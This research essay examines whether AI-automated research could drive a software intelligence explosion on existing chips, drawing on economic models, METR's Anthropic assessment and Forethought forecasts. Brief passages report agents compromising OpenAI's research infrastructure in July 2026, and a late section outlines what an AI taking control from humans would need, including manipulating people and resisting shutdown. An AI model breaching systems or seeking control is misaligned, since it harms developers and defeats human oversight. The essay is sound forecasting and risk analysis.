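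Ho and Whitfill estimate s from spending, because a company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Leaving out staff who do no research, counting stock-based pay and including more kinds of research spending raises compute's share to about 75%. They use two thirds, roughly the middle of that range, which divides every estimate of r by three. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.63, and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. With β at 1, an r of 0.63 would make each doubling of efficiency take about 29% longer than the last.

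The correction puts all the central estimates below 1, the threshold for acceleration, but it doesn't rule acceleration out. The top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, still just above the threshold. With r at 1.89, progress would accelerate if compute's share were below 47%.

The corrected figure also assumes that better software never reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell as quickly as the compute needed for AI labour, r would return to 1.89. If it fell at half that rate, counted in doublings, r would be about 1.26. The disagreement over near-frontier experiments is therefore enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. Davidson and Houlden also hold compute for experiments constant in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*.

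Faster software progress would raise r. Ho and Whitfill assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that the rate is closer to tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If research inputs grew as before, this would roughly double r, and the corrected value for language models would be about 1.3. But Ho also warns that part of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs rather than research, in which case r is lower than it appears.

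### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

A study that Ho led in 2024 estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the improvements responsible. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the changes they tested, from the older LSTM design to a modern transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Even with published estimates for other improvements included, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

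They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes to measure how the transformer's advantage changes with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If this trend is extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch to early transformers made training 352 times more efficient. The new balance between model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale multiply it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. At a millionth of that scale, the gain over the whole period might have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

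These results weaken Davidson's point that algorithmic progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Some of that progress may have come from using one old discovery, the transformer, in ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues show that the usual measure of progress can mislead because it depends on which older model is used for comparison. In their projection, the latest transformers' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. Their advantage over an earlier type of transformer stays at a factor of two, so a comparison with that model would show no progress.

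An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of what could happen once training runs stop growing. In it, capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms, A. If T stays at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing, because the training runs are too small to benefit.

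Scale also affects which discoveries researchers can make. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast released in November, James Tillman and Davidson discuss breakthroughs like the transformer, whose benefits appear only at large scale, and what this would mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Small tests could make a great discovery look minor. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

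Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this could count either for or against a software explosion. The case against an explosion relies on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Those results imply that if training runs had stayed the same size, training efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of that slower progress came from the transformer.

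On the other hand, each increase in scale may make new algorithms worth discovering. In that case, past progress at smaller scales would be a poor guide to how much remains to be found. If an intelligence explosion began after training runs had grown 100,000-fold, many improvements that are useless today might become available. By this argument, the size of the chip stock when the factories close could matter more than its later growth.

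These results provide only limited evidence. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that the conclusions about real training runs extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The study also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became central to training, and includes no experiments on data. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his February essay without much growth in training compute, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data. If AI researchers can keep improving the data, larger training runs may be less necessary.

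Developers may also have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers with fixed compute would have a reason to look for methods that use it better, as university laboratories already do to some extent. DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips, is a partial example. According to Josephson, it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale, so its success doesn't show that small experiments are enough.

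### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data will add little. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers. Researchers could also take methods that work in small training runs and test them in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues have since done a version of this, though only with very small models.

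*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests varying labour as well as compute. Doing this with human staff would be expensive, so a company could use AI agents instead. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour would reveal little about the ceiling. With equal weights, the production function predicts that twice as many researchers would make progress 1.41 times faster if ρ is 0, and 1.38 times faster if ρ is −0.4. No survey could detect that difference. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be 10 times faster if ρ is 0 and 3.9 times faster if ρ is −0.4, which an experiment might distinguish. Nobody can hire a hundred times as many researchers for a test, but a company could run a hundred times as many agents while holding the experiment budget fixed.

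In the closest published experiment, which METR reported in July 2026, AI agents with increasing budgets tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but largely stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. This shows that returns on AI research spending can diminish quickly. The budget covered both the agents' thinking and their experiments, so the result doesn't show that compute was the obstacle. Tests on such a small model are cheap, and the agents may simply have run out of good ideas.

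Company records could provide further evidence. If AI labour keeps getting cheaper and companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on it, labour is probably replacing experiments. If that share shrinks, experiments are probably the scarcer input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not publish the share, and staff would also have used the models more as they improved. Testing whether small-scale discoveries still work at full scale would take a training run that only a few companies can afford.

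## What AI-assisted research has shown so far

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and METR sent staff to Anthropic to find out whether progress there had sped up. METR concluded that it had, probably by a factor of about two. But both companies' compute grew over the same period, so none of these figures shows what better software would achieve without more hardware.

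### Code, tasks and research

Most of the companies' figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Each company measured itself.

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of newly merged code that its AI, Claude, wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code that a typical engineer merges per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 |
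| Anthropic | Estimates by 130 research staff of their output with AI, compared with having none | Median of about four times in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work | 3.1 in mid-August 2026, below 1 before June |
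| OpenAI | Experiments per researcher who runs them | In August 2026, the highest since records began in January 2025 |

The amount of code written, the number of tasks finished and the speed of research are different quantities. Code is only one ingredient of research, and when it takes less effort to write, people use more of it for each result. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the code written, eight times the code doubles the research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. This conclusion assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in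 productivity.

Finished tasks are closer to research, but they vary in value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save four years. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

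OpenAI's agents also still need human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these counts, because the work hardest to automate, and possibly compute, will increasingly limit research.

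*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how to get from such counts to the pace of research. Its basic model is a chain of elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. More capable AI finds algorithmic improvements faster, and better algorithms make the next AI more capable. Multiplying the elasticities of these two steps gives the strength of the main loop. Another elasticity measures whether past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find. With all outside inputs fixed, progress accelerates if

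(effect of past improvements) + (effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI) > 1.

Suppose the three values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0.5 is the effect of AI on research. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the growth rate would fall as algorithms improved. If the effect of AI on research doubled to 1, the total would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. Eight times as much code matters only if it increases this effect, which also depends on human judgement and on compute for experiments.

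Staff estimates of their own productivity are a direct but unreliable measure of AI's effect on research. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that, taken literally, the fourfold estimate means Anthropic would be as well off without any AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this equivalence very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it had too few respondents, and questions too coarse, to reveal much about risk.

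### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees to Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

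The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. After weighing the rest of the evidence, METR settled on a factor of about two and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

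Adding other developers' models to the analysis reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely it reflects ability in messier work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, for example, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent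 further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR took no payment and disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Another METR employee, without that conflict, checked this person's work.

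Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress as a warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

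### How much of the speed-up came from compute

METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up, so the extra progress must have come from software. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Suppose software and training compute each used to supply half of progress. If total progress doubles while the contribution of training compute stays the same, software must supply three times as much as before. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and AI has sped up only labour, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied labour by 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because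 faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

This calculation assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did, because researchers who can test more ideas make extra research compute more valuable. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

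software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI triples effective labour and the company triples research compute to match, software progress triples. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI. The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. Extra compute has to come from new chips, from training or from paying customers. If it was hard to obtain, Anthropic may have added less, and AI would then account for more of the acceleration.

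The two estimates have very different implications for AI progress without new chips. Suppose software and training compute each supplied half of the old pace, and software now supplies three times its old amount. Without the extra boost to research compute, tripling labour would have multiplied software progress by only 3^0.55, or about 1.8, so software would supply about 0.9 of the old total pace. If training compute also stopped growing, overall progress would be slightly slower than before AI began to help. If Cotra is right that AI multiplied labour about ninefold with no extra research compute, software alone would still supply one and a half times the old total pace. Even that figure includes the ordinary yearly growth in research compute, which would also end if the chip factories closed.

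Epoch AI finds that rising revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI increase their compute faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI notes that its compute grew significantly while its researchers were running more experiments, so it does not attribute all of the extra experiments to AI agents. Extra compute may also explain an earlier acceleration in the length of task AI can complete. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that this length was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and the paper predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of their compute.

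### Naam's argument against an explosion

Naam published his sceptical argument in September, before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superintelligent in some narrow fields, but he argues that gains on benchmarks translate into smaller gains in real research. To show this, he compares measured progress with the forecasts in *AI 2027* and converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's time horizons. He thinks real-world research resembles neither the benchmarks nor the forecasts.

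Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. AI may therefore have to keep improving just to stop progress from slowing. He sees no sign of a runaway acceleration in the trends, and he reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that the feedback loop is weak.

Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger uses the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. That paper's own calculation puts the gain at about 9% per index point against the 15% needed, so the effect would have to be only about 1.7 times as large. Since both estimates use the same model, they must differ mostly because of the measurements put into it. Naam agrees that better data are needed and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

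METR's results weaken Naam's claim that no acceleration is visible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress apart from a single jump in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. But one doubling of the pace doesn't mean it will keep rising. Naam's main claim is about whether progress could sustain itself, which METR did not measure.

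### How the choice of scale can hide an acceleration

Naam's case also depends on how capability is measured. Ord raised this problem with chess ratings, which rose in roughly a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. Suppose a chess program's computing power doubles every year and each doubling adds 50 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, a player who leads by d points has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 in their favor, counting a draw as half a win.

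| Year | Computing power | Rating gain | Odds against the original program | Share of points won against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 256 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The program's improvement is steady when measured by rating, accelerating when measured by its odds of winning, and slowing when measured by its share of the game points. These descriptions are all correct, as is a sceptic's possible objection that the first 50 rating points took one doubling from a tiny base, while the last 50 took as much extra computing as all the earlier gains combined.

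Forecasts of when AI will take over research also depend on how the trend is extrapolated. The share of Anthropic's work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If it kept rising by 25 percentage points every five months, it would reach 90% in about September 2027. The odds that AI did a given piece of work rose 35-fold over the same period, from 1:99 to about 1:3. If they kept growing at that rate, the share would reach 90% in about January 2027. Two data points are too few to determine which pattern is right.

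The growth of a total can speed up even when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing steadily at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at about tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. An index of AI capability could speed up for the same reason if a fast-improving skill such as coding came to dominate it.

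Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the curve fitted to the data. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting seven shapes to its measures of capability, including a straight line, a line with breaks, a quadratic and an exponential. Another used separate straight lines for models that reason at length and models that do not. If the newer reasoning models have improved faster from the start, a single smooth curve through both groups would look like continuous acceleration, even though the pace changed only once, when reasoning models arrived.

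For the question of self-improvement, however, logarithmic scales work best. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines acceleration as a rise in the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency while outside inputs stay fixed, which appears on a logarithmic scale as a line bending upwards. The paper's estimate of 9% per point treats the capabilities index as roughly logarithmic, because each point is worth the same percentage. A straight line on the index therefore means steady exponential growth, and METR's result means that the growth rate rose.

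Naam's point about resources still applies after the axis is changed. If the line stayed straight only because staff and compute kept growing, it would bend downwards when they stopped growing, unless AI labour grew fast enough to compensate. Whether the line would bend depends on how fast efficiency grew compared with the inputs. r measures this, and a chart of capability alone cannot show it.

### Measurements that would separate software from compute

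The most useful figure would be the training compute needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But researchers achieved those reductions with the help of a growing stock of chips, and matching such an old model may be weak evidence about progress on the newest ones. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

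The efficiency figures therefore need to come with a record of what went into the research. The paper recommends that companies publish their internal rate of algorithmic progress, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report similar figures, since current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside the companies or don't specify what to report. If efficiency grew faster while a company's research compute stayed flat, that would be direct evidence for a software explosion. Deliberately varying compute, as researchers have proposed, would provide even stronger evidence.

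Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. All of the gain comes from rewriting software, but Anthropic needed more than better software to create the more capable model, and code cannot keep getting faster once it uses the chip fully. In another test, Claude agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23%. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, a problem sceptics expect with small experiments.

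These tests may soon become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks have the same problem, because its models already score close to the maximum on many of them.

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training, and the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. This was close to a natural experiment in how much researchers depend on compute, but OpenAI published only the compute figures, not how many useful improvements its researchers found before, during and after the shutdown. Even those counts would have given only a rough idea, because teams were also busy adapting to new security rules. In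 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, and the compute allocated to Astra fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved compute to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

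## How far software could go on existing chips, and how far is dangerous

Chips limit what software can do. No program could make a pocket calculator think like a scientist, for example. If chip production stopped, AI progress would eventually reach the limit of existing chips. The distance to that limit affects how long an acceleration could last and how capable AI would be when it ended. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient than it is when the first AI that can do all AI research arrives.

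### Using the brain to estimate the limits

The estimate first compares AI training with human learning, then human learning with the best learning possible. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central figure, performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train and then works as efficiently as a human expert. Human learning would be 10,000 times more efficient than that AI's training. Because both figures are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden allow for a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. If the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, for example, the gap is only a hundredfold.

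Human learning is not perfect either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and guess how much each could add.

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
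| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because it seems extreme and some gains may overlap. Adding the first step gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that this involves a good deal of guesswork. The largest historical gain they cite is about a hundredfold over three years.

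James Tillman, also of Forethought, doubts the largest item in the table. That item is based on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance depends on its size and training data. They imply that a model should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the same laws applied to the brain, a far smaller one with far more data could learn equally well with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation. In Forethought's November podcast, Tillman questions an estimate in which the ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years.

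An argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives another reason for doubt. The Chinchilla laws express a model's prediction error as

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the quantity of data, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large network would remove the middle term. Starting from a well-balanced model, that would reduce the data needed for the same error only about tenfold, as Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Yet people hear and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve altogether. If so, the Chinchilla curve cannot show how much computation a better-balanced brain would save.

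Without the disputed item, the other six gains multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, and the total distance becomes 5 to 15. Tillman's objection therefore reduces the total less than it might seem to, unless the remaining gains also overlap.

Differences in research skill among scientists are another argument for a high ceiling. A commenter on an essay by Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, suggests that the very best scientists may learn ten times as much from each experiment as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains are almost the same. Much larger changes to the design of a mind could probably produce even better researchers. This is a good reason to doubt that the best humans are near the limit, but it doesn't show that AI could find such designs or run them on today's chips.

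### What Davidson and Houlden forecast

Davidson and Houlden's model starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but software progress speeds up by much less because parallel workers duplicate effort and experiments still need compute. Five surveyed researchers gave answers that implied a 10-fold speed-up when they estimated the total directly, and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated each source separately. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.

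What happens next depends on r. After allowing for the fixed supply of compute, they estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance, when training has become about 70 times more efficient. In this central case, progress slows over the remaining five sixths.

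Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They measured the results in years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace, when better software and more compute together raised effective compute about tenfold a year. Three years of progress at that pace is a thousandfold gain, the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone will produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it will produce more than ten.

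These one-year forecasts depend surprisingly little on acceleration. Software supplied half of the earlier progress, so it must improve six times faster to deliver three years of total progress in one year, and twenty times faster to deliver ten. The last column below shows the chance that the initial speed-up is large enough by itself, using Davidson and Houlden's range and ignoring the ceiling.

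| Progress | Time taken | Their forecast | If the initial pace simply held |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Acceleration matters mainly for the four-month forecasts, because over a full year the cases in which progress speeds up roughly offset those in which it slows or reaches the ceiling. So the weakest part of the one-year forecasts is the guess about the initial speed-up. If a shortage of experiments limited software progress to 5.7 times its present pace, as it would with ρ at −0.4, AI would fall just short of even three years of progress in one year.

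The speed-up may also be smaller because less capable AI will already have found many of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but they also started this version further from the ceiling and with a higher r. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

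### Whether AI would run out of data

The model assumes that more effective compute will keep improving AI as it has in the past, but this improvement also depends on suitable data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson does not expect a software explosion to need ever more data, because better software includes methods that learn more from the same amount. He expects two other data problems to slow the explosion.

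The first is data quality. Developers now improve their data by filtering text, paying experts to demonstrate their work and building practice tasks from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. The second is the lack of training material about new methods. AI learned today's methods from millions of explanations and programs written by people. When it invents a replacement for the transformer, there will be no textbooks about it, so AI may be worse at using its own invention than at using the transformer.

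Davidson argues that these problems would lengthen every step without stopping the acceleration. For example, steps of 4, 3 and 2.25 months would become 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months if each took 50% longer. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. But the argument works only if the percentage slowdown stays about the same from step to step. If good data became much harder to create at each new level of ability, later steps might take longer than earlier ones.

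Critics doubt that AI could learn most human skills inside a data centre. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most tasks nobody has recorded the steps. The internet is full of working code, but for negotiation or running a company it mostly offers commentary. Reed compares learning from this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would not help where there is nothing to learn from. Simulations would not fill the gap, because AI could not tell whether they were realistic. Some information also doesn't exist until someone acts in the real world, such as whether customers will buy a product once it is offered to them.

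Davidson replies that critics confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero learning method mastered both games. AI could develop a method that learns as efficiently as people do, test it on very different digital tasks and then apply it to real jobs. Recordings of 1,000 people working for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience. Davidson guesses that AI could then automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

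Reed thinks the difficulty then lies in testing. An AI needs realistic problems to judge which learning method is better, and tests can mislead. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming benchmark. Good practice tasks are also hard to make. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them for AI developers, told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that making them depends heavily on scarce human experts. Reed expects such difficulties to add several years to the process.

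The outcome could differ by skill. Developers can observe AI research in their own offices and check much of it automatically, so Davidson's case is strongest for that skill. Reed's case is strongest for politics, business and war, where results come slowly and depend on other people. A software explosion might therefore produce an AI that is far better than humans at programming but mediocre at gaining political power.

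### Four abilities and what each requires

How dangerous such an AI would be depends on which abilities had improved. Superhuman AI research, large-scale cyberattacks, help with weapons and taking control from humans depend on the physical world in different ways.

| Ability | New physical technology needed? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI research | No | Chips for running AI and for experiments |
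| Large-scale cyberattack | No | Access to networks, and the ability to outpace defenders |
| Help with weapons | No, for weapons that people already know how to make | People, materials and practical work |
| Taking control from humans | Not if enough people cooperate | Many skills at once, and control of essential industries |

**AI research** does no large-scale harm by itself, but it could bring the other abilities sooner. AI already does some of this work at Anthropic, but METR found that it still needs human help to contribute much to the most important parts of model training.

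**Cyberattack** may need little or no extra software progress. Its targets are already online, and Davidson expects developers to train AI researchers partly on cybersecurity tasks because the skills overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which shows that current models can get past some real defences. An attack on a whole society would be much harder, because it would have to defeat many different systems and keep working while people used their own AI to help repair them.

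The danger of **help with weapons** depends on who receives it. An AI could supply missing expertise, but a person would still have to obtain materials and do the practical work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. Models have improved a great deal since then, which suggests that this danger could arise before AI can automate research, though it doesn't prove that they could guide a novice through every practical step.

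**Taking control** would require the most capability. An AI would have to plan over long periods, manipulate or recruit people, and withstand attempts to stop it. It could rely on existing armies, factories and power stations if it had human allies. Otherwise it would need machines to maintain the industries that keep its chips running, which is why some writers consider advanced robots or molecular manufacturing. Little evidence suggests that present models are close to being able to take control. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, though its review covered only risks from automated research.

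Nobody has established how many orders of magnitude of software progress separate today's AI from any of these abilities. Cyberattack and help with weapons may require so little further progress that the ceiling on software hardly matters. Taking control is more likely to require much better software. It also depends on skill with people and institutions, which is why Reed's objection applies to it most strongly.

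### A dangerous jump that slows down throughout

AI could cross one of these thresholds quickly even if its progress never accelerated. Suppose r is 0.8 and β is 1, so every improvement makes the next one slower to find. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the normal growth of software efficiency at about 1.1 log units a year, or roughly threefold. Suppose full automation makes progress ten times faster at first, and a lack of compute never holds research back. The Jones equation becomes

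(1/A) dA/dt = 11A^(−0.2),

where A starts at 1 and t is in years. Its solution is

A = (1 + 2.2t)^5.

| Gain in software efficiency | Time after automation | Time at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 months | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 8 months | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 1.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 times | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 100,000 times | 4.1 years | 10.5 years |

The first tenfold gain takes three months, the second five and the third eight. Progress slows from the first day, but after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, software is still improving about 2.5 times as fast as it does now. Progress slows to today's pace only after a 100,000-fold gain. By Tadepalli's strict definition, this is not an intelligence explosion.

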